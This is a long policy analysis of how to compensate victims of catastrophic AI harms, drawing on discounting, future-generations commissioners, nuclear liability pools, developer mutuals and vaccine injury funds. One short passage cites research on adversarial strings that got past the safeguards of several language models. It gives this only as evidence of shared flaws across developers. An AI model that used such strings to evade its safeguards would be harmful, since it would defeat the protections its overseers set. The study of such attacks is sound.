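A $100 billion safeguard that is certain to prevent the damage 100 years from now is a waste of money at a 3% discount rate but a bargain at 1%. Whether the discount is fair depends on the reason for it.

One reason to discount future losses is economic growth. If incomes rise by 2% a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century, and losing a given sum will hurt them less. This is a good reason to discount ordinary financial losses, but a poor one to discount a catastrophe that leaves people poorer than their ancestors. It also does not make a death matter less.

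Another reason to discount future damage is that it may never happen, perhaps because someone invents a repair. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that something will make the danger irrelevant, $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now should count as about $905 billion. But an analyst who has already multiplied the damage by its probability should not discount it again for the same reason.

Uncertainty about the discount rate itself has the opposite effect. If 1% and 3% are equally likely to be right, the average present value of the damage in 100 years is $211 billion. That is equivalent to discounting at about 1.6%, which is below the 2% midpoint because the 1% case contributes most of the average.

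Discounting for time alone means giving less weight to a harm only because it happens later. Parfit points out that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thinks this is indefensible, and that seems right, because a girl poisoned in 60 years will suffer as much as a girl poisoned today. Some economists worry that without this discount the present generation would have to make enormous sacrifices for its descendants. But that is a reason to limit how much anyone must sacrifice, which can be done openly without pretending that later deaths matter less.

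### A guardian for future people

Future people cannot consent, but someone could speak for them. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law to advise public bodies and review how they consider the long term. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto a decision or fine anyone.

In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, then the future generations commissioner for Wales, had opposed it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made. She had at least argued for future residents before the government made its decision.

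A guardian for AI would need more power than the Welsh law provides, because that law covers public bodies, while private companies decide when to deploy frontier models. The guardian would have to see a developer's test results in advance and be able to delay a deployment, at least long enough to publish an objection. Such offices are also easy to weaken, and future people cannot vote to keep them. Israel's parliament let its commission for future generations lapse after about five years, and Hungary reduced its commissioner to a deputy ombudsman in 2012.

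For the same reason, a guardian's approval is a poor substitute for consent. Voters can remove a legislature that represents them badly, but Maya cannot remove a guardian who retired before she was born. It is also unclear whose values the guardian would apply. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the study of existential risk for relying on strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (adding up everyone's well-being) and transhumanism (the view that there is value in becoming more than human). Cremer and Kemp believe few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

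A guardian who agreed with Greaves and MacAskill might delay a valuable medical model for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, while one who agreed with Finneron-Burns would give much more weight to the patients waiting for it. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be right, but a guardian would have a stronger claim to speak for future people if it defended interests that almost all of them will have, such as safe water, working hospitals and the ability to reverse earlier decisions. Kumar's standpoints rest on such widely shared interests.

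### Money set aside early

A developer or government could also save money now to pay for damage later. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a constitutionally protected sovereign wealth fund meant to benefit the distant future. Curran exempts money left in trust from her argument because it may have a high probability of reaching future people.

The $52 billion in the table would grow to $1 trillion in 100 years if it were invested and earned 3% a year above inflation. But discounting the damage does not set any money aside. If a government discounts the damage to $52 billion, decides that prevention is too expensive and saves nothing, future people get the damage and no compensation.

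Saving for an unlikely loss is harder. If the $1 trillion loss had a 1% chance of happening, developers might pay only its expected present value, $520 million. That would grow to $10 billion, 1% of what the victims would need if the loss occurred. To cover the full loss, the fund would have to pool many independent risks or collect far more than the expected loss.

The US Nuclear Waste Fund shows how a plan can go wrong even when the money is collected. From 1983, nuclear power companies paid the government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, and passed the cost on to their customers. In return, the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by January 31, 1998. In 1987, Congress limited the search for a permanent repository to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state fought the plan, and the Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010. A federal appeals court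 then ruled that the government could not keep charging the fee without properly assessing the cost of disposal, and the government stopped collecting it in 2014.

By the early 2020s, the fund had more than $40 billion on its books, but the fuel still had no repository. The companies had sued over the broken promise, and the government had paid them more than $10 billion in damages from general taxpayer money, not from the fund.

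A compensation fund for AI damage might do better than the Nuclear Waste Fund, because sending people money is much easier than building a repository. It would still need rules that let victims collect without waiting for a legislature to approve each payment. It should also invest differently. The government put the Nuclear Waste Fund's fees into its own bonds and spent the cash, so future taxpayers will have to supply the money when it is needed. If an AI fund did the same, Maya's generation would be paying its own compensation. Norway's oil fund avoids this problem by investing abroad, and has grown to well over $1 trillion.

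A worldwide AI catastrophe could make foreign shares worthless too, so some of the money would be better spent beforehand on things that would still be useful afterwards, such as offline copies of medical and land records, or hospital equipment that works without a network.

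## How do nuclear insurance pools share risk, and could AI developers do the same?

American nuclear power companies promise to pay for one another's accidents after they happen, which avoids tying up most of the money they would otherwise have to save for a disaster that may never come. This arrangement dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and several writers on AI liability want developers to adopt something like it. It paid promptly after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but no American accident has yet been large enough to make the companies pay for one another.

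### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build reactors. It limits the industry's liability for an accident and gives victims an assured source of compensation up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a reactor's owner must assume all liability to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

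An insurer pays first. Each site needs $500 million of private liability insurance. The premium for a site with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the rest equally. This payment is called a retrospective premium because owners owe it only after an accident. After a $2 billion accident, each owner would pay about $15.8 million per reactor. The most an owner can owe is about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if claims may exceed all the money available.

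| Layer | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | One policy | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | 5% of the premiums | $0.75 billion |
| Most the industry can owe | | $16.26 billion |

(Retrospective premiums came to only about $13 billion before an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

The owners keep this money until someone needs it, but they have to prove every year that they could pay. US federal regulations (eCFR) list the acceptable proofs, which include a bank's letter of credit and accounts showing that enough cash would be available within three months. If an owner refuses to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim over the owner's property and suspend its licence.

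Victims of a very large accident might wait years for their money. An owner owes at most $24.7 million per reactor per year for any one accident, so the pool could collect only about $2.3 billion a year and would take more than six years to collect all the premiums. Once payments pass 15% of the pool, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

The nuclear industry's liability for an accident is capped at $16.3 billion. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to consider further help but does not identify a source of money. After a $20 billion accident, victims would have $3.7 billion of uncovered losses unless Congress voted to help them.

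### Who inspects the reactors

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the $500 million policies. Trout considers it a good example of an insurer that helps prevent accidents. ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the power companies' mutual insurer, covers damage to their own sites, not harm to the public. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and cleaning it up. It introduced the rule after the accident at Three Mile Island, where the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

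The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after that accident. INPO sends teams to inspect plants and spreads good practice between companies, and NEIL requires its members to join. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how, after a power company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

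The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1996 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. American plants became safer in the years after INPO was created, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO.

### What happened after Three Mile Island

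In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. When the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, the insurers already had money available for them. Adjusters gave families living expenses in advance and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and the families sent back several thousand dollars.

The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. Most of these purely financial losses would probably have gone unpaid under ordinary negligence law. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million available to insurers at the time.

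People who believed that radiation had made them ill did much worse. About 2,000 of them sued, and in 1996 a federal judge dismissed their claims for lack of evidence that they had received a harmful dose. The last litigation ended in 2003. The NRC had also decided that the accident was not severe enough to trigger the rule that makes owners give up their defences. Victims could face both problems under an AI law, because they would still have to prove what caused their loss, and a regulator might decide that their accident did not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

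### Who paid for Fukushima

When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down, Japanese law made the plant's owner, TEPCO, liable for all the damage to the public, with no cap and no need to prove fault. The law required financial security of only ¥120 billion for the site, then about $1.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages have exceeded $90 billion, more than 60 times the required security.

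TEPCO could not pay that bill and stay in business. The government created a body to fund its compensation payments, and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay the money through yearly contributions, and their customers bear much of the cost through electricity bills. Japan therefore ended up with something like a retrospective pool, but only after the accident. Before the accident, the other companies did not know they would have to pay for TEPCO's failure, so they had less reason to check its sea defences.

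The Congressional Research Service estimates that an accident involving three reactors in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count separately. If the damage came to $90 billion, Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42.2 billion.

### How large is the hidden subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy because it saves reactor owners from insuring against the worst accidents. If *p* is a reactor's yearly chance of an accident, *L* the loss and *C* the cap, the subsidy is roughly *p* × (*L* − *C*). For a $90 billion accident and a $16.3 billion cap, the subsidy would be about $74,000 per reactor per year if the chance were one in a million, and $7.4 million if it were one in 10,000.

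Published estimates of the subsidy also vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. Inflation and changes to the cap explain only a little of this difference. Most of it comes from assumptions about accidents too rare to measure. Estimates for AI would be even less certain.

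Supporters of the act reply that it gives victims an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Whether victims gain depends on the owner's assets. If an owner with $10 billion caused a $90 billion accident, victims would get at most $10 billion from an ordinary lawsuit but up to $16.3 billion through the pool. If the owner had $50 billion, victims could get over $30 billion less under the cap than from a lawsuit. Anthropic had up to $212 billion in cash after its share sale, so copying the nuclear cap could leave victims of an AI catastrophe with much less than they could win in court now.

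### How the nuclear treaties differ

Many European countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, which makes a plant's operator liable without proof of fault and protects its suppliers from claims. According to Tran, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government €500 million and member states together €300 million. The governments' layers come from a supplementary treaty signed in Brussels. The total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American amount, but countries can require more. Germany, for instance, does not cap its operators' liability.

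The United States belongs to a different treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015. Each member sets up its own compensation system, and all members contribute to an extra layer of funds above it.

| | Price-Anderson Act | Paris Convention and supplement | Supplementary Compensation convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | The site's insurer, $500 million | The operator or its insurer, at least €700 million | The national system of the country where the accident happens |
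| Pays next | Owners of all reactors, up to $15.8 billion | That country's government, €500 million | All member countries, about $57 million for an American accident |
| Pays after that | Congress, if it chooses | All member countries, €300 million | Nobody under the treaty |

The extra $57 million would add only about 0.35% to the American total. American law requires nuclear suppliers to pay the country's contributions. Congress passed that law in 2007, but in early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working out how to divide the cost among them. AI developers would probably argue over their shares too.

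The treaties' rules on lawsuits might be more useful for AI than their money. Both treaties generally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happens, and other members must recognise the judgment. A similar rule for AI would spare Wanjiru, the patient in Nairobi, a second lawsuit to enforce her judgment in California. But negotiators would first have to agree on where an AI accident happens, because the developer, the data centre, the attacker and the hospital could be in four countries.

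### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

Kierans and colleagues see nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine, though they acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Trout's 2024 paper proposes a liability regime that closely follows the nuclear model. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would also have to carry insurance.

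Trout argues that making one party liable reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy. The liability cap would be well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, so it would take little from victims. Trout suggests raising it far beyond $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. The government would deal with losses too large to insure.

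Making the developer solely liable may be the hardest part to copy. After a reactor accident, it is usually obvious which reactor released the radiation. Harm from an AI agent may involve one company's model, another's software and a third's decision to switch off the safeguards. If the third company could not be liable, it would have less reason to leave the safeguards on. Tran also expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover incidents of different severity should have.

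In a 2025 article, Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the policy's limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A nuclear site with one reactor pays only about 0.2% of its limit. Insurers might not sell an AI developer a policy much above $500 million.

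Trout nevertheless wants the law to require about $2 billion or more in insurance for specified catastrophic risks. A developer could not meet the requirement with a subsidiary that insured only its parent, because the subsidiary would have no reason to be stricter than the parent. Lawmakers would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to create a compulsory pool of insurance companies if developers did not. This would probably secure the $2 billion in coverage, but that would be only 1% of what developers might owe if they were liable for up to $200 billion.

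### Making developers pay for each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if damages exceed the responsible developer's ability to pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Friedman takes the idea from American state guaranty associations, which make other insurers pay a failed insurer's policyholders.

This could help with the judgment-proof problem even if an accident never happens. In the earlier example of a possible $500 billion loss, a developer with $100 billion of assets rejected a $1 billion safeguard because it would save the developer only $0.5 billion. If five rivals had to pay the other $400 billion, the safeguard would save them $2 billion, or $0.4 billion each. They could pay half of its price and still be $1.5 billion better off in total.

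Each rival would prefer the others to contribute, but five companies can bargain with one another more easily than 8 billion potential victims can. The companies could also share safety software, which is easy to copy, or inspect one another. All this depends on courts holding developers liable, as Friedman recognises.

Sharing the cost could also create moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money first. But bankrupting that company could break up its safety staff or transfer its models to a less careful owner, so Friedman also considers letting the other companies pay earlier and treating their payments as loans.

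Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, AI revenue and model size. These figures are easy to check, but they measure how big a developer is more than how careful it is. A developer would get no discount for buying the $1 billion safeguard, but it would get one for training a smaller model, even if that model were more dangerous.

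Without a cap, a large enough accident could also bankrupt companies that did nothing wrong. The five rivals would each owe $80 billion of the remaining $400 billion. If two could not pay, the other three would each owe about $133 billion.

### Federal reinsurance and a developers' mutual

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. In nuclear power, the industry's pool is instead for large accidents. Stetler's plan would give victims of a catastrophe a firmer promise than Congress gives victims of a reactor accident, but it could leave taxpayers with most of the bill. Unless developers paid a fair price for the reinsurance, it would subsidise them much as critics say the cap on nuclear liability subsidises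 the nuclear industry.

The newest plan, which Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed in September 2026, is for a developers' mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared research. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. An earlier article by the same three, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, points to the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

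All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which could gain business if lawmakers made AI insurance compulsory. Trout (2026) discloses the connection in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* and adds that the research came before the job and had no funding from AIUC.

### Are six companies enough?

If six AI developers had to raise the $15.8 billion that the owners of 95 reactors could owe, each developer would owe about $2.6 billion, compared with about $166 million per reactor. The table also shows what the other five would owe if the responsible developer had failed and they had to cover its share.

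| Amount the pool must raise | Each share if all six pay | Each share if one has failed |
|---|---|---|
| $15.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $16.7 billion | $20 billion |
| $500 billion | $83.3 billion | $100 billion |

The richest developers could afford the $2.6 billion in the first row. For Anthropic, that would be a little over 1% of its $212 billion. A power company that owned 20 reactors could already owe $3.3 billion. AI developers could therefore realistically match the nuclear pool's $15.8 billion, but that would cover only about 3% of a $500 billion catastrophe.

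A pool of six also depends heavily on each member. If one developer failed to pay, the AI pool would lose 17% of its money unless the others paid more, whereas the nuclear pool loses about 1% if one reactor's owner fails to pay. Equal shares would also be unfair to a developer with only $5 billion, which could lose more than half its money because of a rival's mistake.

Developers could agree to pay more quickly than reactor owners do. Under the nuclear limit on yearly payments, each of the six would owe only about $390 million a year. A hospital that needed to replace its computers might have to borrow while it waited for compensation. A government could pay victims immediately and collect from the developers later, as the NRC can when a reactor owner doesn't pay.

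### Flaws that several models share

A pool works best when accidents strike one member at a time. Reactors can fail together, as three did at Fukushima after a single tsunami, but AI models may be even more likely to do so because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes strings of characters that got past the safeguards of openly downloadable models. Some of the same strings also worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

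If one attack used three developers' models and caused $15.8 billion of damage through each, the six members would owe $7.9 billion each instead of $2.6 billion. Customers might also abandon all six, cutting their income just as these payments came due. Members could prepare by keeping government bonds in escrow or buying bank guarantees, both of which the NRC accepts from reactor owners. They could also raise money from investors outside the industry, for instance through catastrophe bonds.

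### Can rivals inspect each other?

When INPO began, most American power companies had a local monopoly, so a company that shared its safety lessons did not lose customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, but competitors sometimes insure one another. Shipowners' mutual clubs cover the liabilities of about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and can ask members for extra money when claims are high. Friedman also notes that many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals.

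An engineer who examined a rival's unreleased model might learn how to build one like it, whereas inspecting a ship reveals little that another shipowner could copy. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to their mutual, but it would probably be safer for the mutual to employ its own inspectors, as ANI does, and bar them from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave.

The liability rule would affect how hard a mutual pushed its members to prevent accidents. Trout points out that under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer to keep safety standards low, because if one member took better precautions, the others would look careless. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for accidents whether or not its members had been careless, so it would have more reason to prevent them.

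### The danger of collusion

Members of a mutual would have good reasons to discuss release dates, safety tests and computing power, but they could use the same meetings to agree not to compete. A delay that looked like caution might be a way to keep prices high. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive American antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

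A narrow exemption could address much of both concerns by letting members share accident reports and agree on minimum safeguards, with government officials present, while keeping any discussion of prices or customers illegal. Agreements to postpone a release would be the hardest case, because they could both protect the public and raise prices. A regulator should probably have to approve each one.

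Developers are already planning a body that could do some of INPO's work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. The plans cover safety testing, accident reports and the certification of auditors, but not sharing the cost of accidents. A mutual could spread that cost among developers and insure only those that met the new body's standards, just as NEIL requires INPO membership.

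Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments by the safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to new competitors. If insurance were compulsory and depended on the body's approval, the three companies could in effect decide who could compete with them, so it would be essential that developers could appeal to someone independent.

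### Developers that refuse to join

An American company cannot legally run a large reactor without belonging to the nuclear pool. Frontier AI developers do not need a comparable federal licence, so a careful developer could leave a voluntary pool. Suppose that five careful developers each cause $100 million of expected losses a year, and a careless one causes $700 million. If the six split the cost equally, each pays $200 million, twice a careful developer's own expected losses. If one careful developer leaves, each remaining member pays $220 million, and another may leave too. Charging each member for its own risk would prevent this, but only if the pool could measure that risk.

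Congress could make membership in the pool a condition of selling frontier models in the United States, and the European Union could do the same. The rule would need a threshold so that a small start-up did not owe $2.6 billion, just as nuclear law exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums. But a small AI model can do more harm than we would expect from its size, and a foreign developer that gives its model away could ignore the rule if it had no American sales to lose.

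Victims of non-members would still need someone to pay them. In Britain, car insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers. An AI pool could likewise pay when an attacker used a non-member's model or when investigators could not identify the model. Members would reasonably object to paying for harm done with outsiders' models, and the arrangement would give outsiders one more reason not to join. But without it, a victim's compensation would depend on which model the attacker chose.

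## What do vaccine injury funds show about paying without proof of fault?

Vaccine injury funds compensate people whom a vaccine has probably harmed, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Lawyers call this no-fault compensation. A tax on every dose finances the main American fund, so the money is collected before anyone is hurt, whereas reactor owners pay retrospective premiums only after an accident. The fund has compensated about half of the people whose claims it has decided. Two other schemes, which handle COVID-19 vaccine claims in the United States and Britain, have accepted fewer than 2% of them.

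### Why Congress created the American fund

In the late 1970s and 1980s, many American families sued over a whooping cough vaccine that is no longer in use. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) attributes the surge in lawsuits partly to sensational television programmes about injured children. Some manufacturers stopped making vaccines, and the rest raised their prices. The law professor Dorit Reiss notes in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* that most of the families lost in court, where they had to prove both that the vaccine caused the harm and that someone was at fault.

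In 1986, Congress passed a compromise that protected vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits and gave injured people an easier way to claim. The argument that injured people have difficulty proving their cases also applies to AI. The argument that lawsuits could drive manufacturers out of the market applies less well, because frontier developers show no sign of leaving over them.

### How the programme works

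A 75-cent tax on each dose funds the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The program covers 16 vaccines, including the flu shot. An injured person files a claim against the government, not the manufacturer, and one of eight "special masters" decides the case much as a judge would.

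Claimants still have to show that the vaccine probably caused their injury, but this is made much easier by a table that lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they start. If an injury is on the table and began in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can prove another cause. For any other injury, the claimant needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

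The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress set both figures in 1986 and has never raised them, although $250,000 then would be worth roughly $750,000 now. The fund usually pays claimants' lawyers too, even when a reasonable claim fails.

Anyone who wants more than $1,000 from a manufacturer has to go through the programme first. They can then accept the award and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. They can also leave if the special master has not decided within 240 days. But the act bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court read this as barring every claim that a vaccine's design was defective.

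### Donald Holmberg's claim

Donald Holmberg, a 70-year-old veteran, got a flu shot on January 28, 2020. His toes went numb on March 10, and he went into the hospital three days later. He had Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The law presumes that a flu shot caused this illness if it began 3 to 42 days after the shot, and March 10 was day 42.

*Holmberg v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (Corcoran, 2024) concerns a claim filed in March 2021. Holmberg and the government first disagreed about when his illness had started. Corcoran, the chief special master, ruled in June 2023 that it had started in time, and in September the government stopped contesting the claim. Holmberg then sought $180,000 for pain and suffering, and the government proposed $110,000. Corcoran awarded $170,000 in October 2024, three and a half years after Holmberg filed.

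Holmberg did not have to show that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. But if the numbness had begun a day later, he would have needed medical evidence that the vaccine caused it. A deadline like this is somewhat arbitrary, but without one the special masters would have to decide causation in every case.

Simpler claims can move faster. Heather Gardner, who injured her shoulder after a flu shot, received $65,215.80 about 15 months after filing (Corcoran, 2026, *Gardner v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*). In return, she gave up any claim that the COVID-19 vaccine she received the same day had caused the injury.

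### How often the funds pay

By August 2026, the programme had decided 26,670 claims and compensated 13,310 of them, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that helps run the programme. The share compensated has risen, reaching 80% in fiscal 2025, partly because the government added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017. The 26,670 claims also include more than 5,000 alleging that vaccines had caused autism. The special masters took almost a decade to resolve these, CBS News reported, and found no credible evidence for the link.

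About 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The number of paid claims is therefore a poor measure of how many people vaccines have injured. Even so, only about two claims were paid for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024.

A different American programme covers COVID-19 vaccines, along with other "countermeasures" used in public health emergencies. It has no judges, does not pay for lawyers and allows no appeal to a court. Taxpayers fund it, and claimants must apply within a year of the dose. By June 2026 it had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

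Britain pays a fixed £120,000, but only to people whom a vaccine has probably left at least 60% disabled. Dalton (2026) reports in *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* that 237 of the 22,079 claims made over COVID-19 vaccines by October 2025 had led to a payment. The 60% rule excludes many people whose injuries the assessors accept as genuine. Between April and September 2025, 15 claimants won the payment and 54 others got nothing because their disability was too mild, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme*.

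| Fund | Claims filed | Decided claims that succeeded | Amount | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, routine vaccines | 30,096 | 50% | About $138,000 on average in fiscal 2025 | 2 to 3 years on average |
| US, emergency countermeasures | 14,760 | 1.9% | Mostly under $10,000 | 6,756 claims undecided |
| UK, COVID-19 vaccines | 22,079 | About 1.4% | £120,000 | A third of undecided claims had waited over a year |

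These percentages reflect differences between the claims as well as how generous each programme is. Hundreds of millions of people had COVID-19 vaccines within a couple of years, so many would have fallen ill soon afterwards by coincidence. But weak evidence explains only some of the emergency programme's refusals, since nearly three-quarters were for missing medical records or a missed deadline. A lawyer might have prevented many of those, and the other American programme would have paid the lawyer's fees.

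COVAX, which supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had a simpler fund covering 92 countries and territories. Donors financed it through a charge on each dose, and people could apply without a lawyer. The payment for death or permanent disability was 12 times the country's yearly output per person, adjusted for severity. In a country with output of $2,000 per person, the payment was $24,000 before the adjustment. Claimants who accepted a payment gave up the right to sue. A similar AI fund would spare Wanjiru, the dialysis patient in Nairobi, a lawsuit in California, but it would pay less for an injury in Kenya than for the same injury in a richer country.

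### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in 2025 that he would overhaul the main American programme. He wants it to cover more conditions, including autism. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that his department planned to propose a table of presumed COVID-19 vaccine injuries that November. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* reported that in October the department announced a clinic for people who become ill after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries.

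Reiss supports a bill from a Democrat and a Republican in Congress that would add special masters, raise the $250,000 limits, move COVID-19 claims to the main programme and give people five years to file instead of three. In Britain, Hodgson (2026) told Parliament in April, in *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme*, that the government had still set no targets for how quickly officials should process claims.

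### Why everyone who benefits should pay

Vaccination protects other people as well as the person who gets the shot. If two vaccinated people in a million are seriously injured, the others are protected partly because those two took part. Leaving the two with the whole cost would be unfair when a small vaccine tax can spread it across everyone vaccinated. The tax follows this principle only roughly, since people who refuse vaccines pay nothing but also benefit from living among vaccinated people.

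Non-users harmed by AI have a stronger claim in one respect than people injured by vaccines. A vaccinated adult has usually agreed to the dose and received some protection from it. Parents agree for their children, though school requirements can make that agreement less voluntary. Wanjiru did not agree to the risk and may have gained nothing from the model. Paying her would not settle whether it was right to expose her to it.

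But vaccinated people also take a risk that their government has recommended for the public good, which is a good reason for the public to share the cost. Developers sell AI mainly for profit, so their customers and shareholders should pay before taxpayers do. A levy on developers' revenue would do this, because developers would either pass it on in their prices or earn less.

### A fund for people harmed by AI

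A fund for non-users could follow the American vaccine programme in most respects, but it would need a different way to establish exposure. Holmberg had a medical record of his flu shot, but Wanjiru has no record showing that an attacker used an AI model against her hospital. A public investigator with the power to demand developers' logs should therefore decide once for each incident whether a model was involved, so that each patient doesn't have to prove it.

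The law could then presume that certain harms resulted from the incident:

| Confirmed incident | Presumed harm | Time limit for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital | Lasting injury from missed treatment | Until a week after treatment resumes |
| An AI agent copies personal records | Identity theft using those records | Two years |
| An AI agent deletes benefit records | Missed payments and the costs they cause | Until staff restore the records |

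Wanjiru would only have to show that she missed dialysis during the shutdown and suffered a lasting injury soon after. The fund could still refuse her claim if it proved another cause. It would not matter which company's model the attacker used, because all the developers would have paid the levy.

An independent tribunal should decide the claims, and its size should depend on the number of cases. Congress fixed the number of special masters who decide vaccine claims at eight, but yearly claims rose by 62% between fiscal 2015 and 2025, and more than 3,400 were waiting at the end of that period. A panel of experts should control the table of presumed harms, because otherwise a new government could rewrite it for political reasons. In January 2021, American officials published a rule removing shoulder injuries from the vaccine table, and their successors cancelled the rule.

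Claimants would choose between accepting an award, which would end their right to sue the developer, and refusing it and going to court. But AI developers should not get the protection vaccine makers have from claims over defective design, because a vaccine needs government approval before it can be sold and most frontier models do not.

### A yearly budget

Nobody knows how many people such a fund would have to pay, so this budget shows only what it would cost under different assumptions. In it, the developers have a combined revenue of $200 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and pay 0.5% of their revenue into the fund. The payment for a death is the American vaccine programme's 1986 figure adjusted for inflation, and the payment for a serious injury is close to the programme's recent average.

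| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | 0.5% of $200 billion | $1,000 million |
| Deaths | 200 at $750,000 | $150 million |
| Serious injuries | 2,000 at $150,000 | $300 million |
| Smaller losses | 20,000 at $5,000 | $100 million |
| Lawyers and other costs | 45% of awards | $248 million |
| Left for the reserve | | $202 million |

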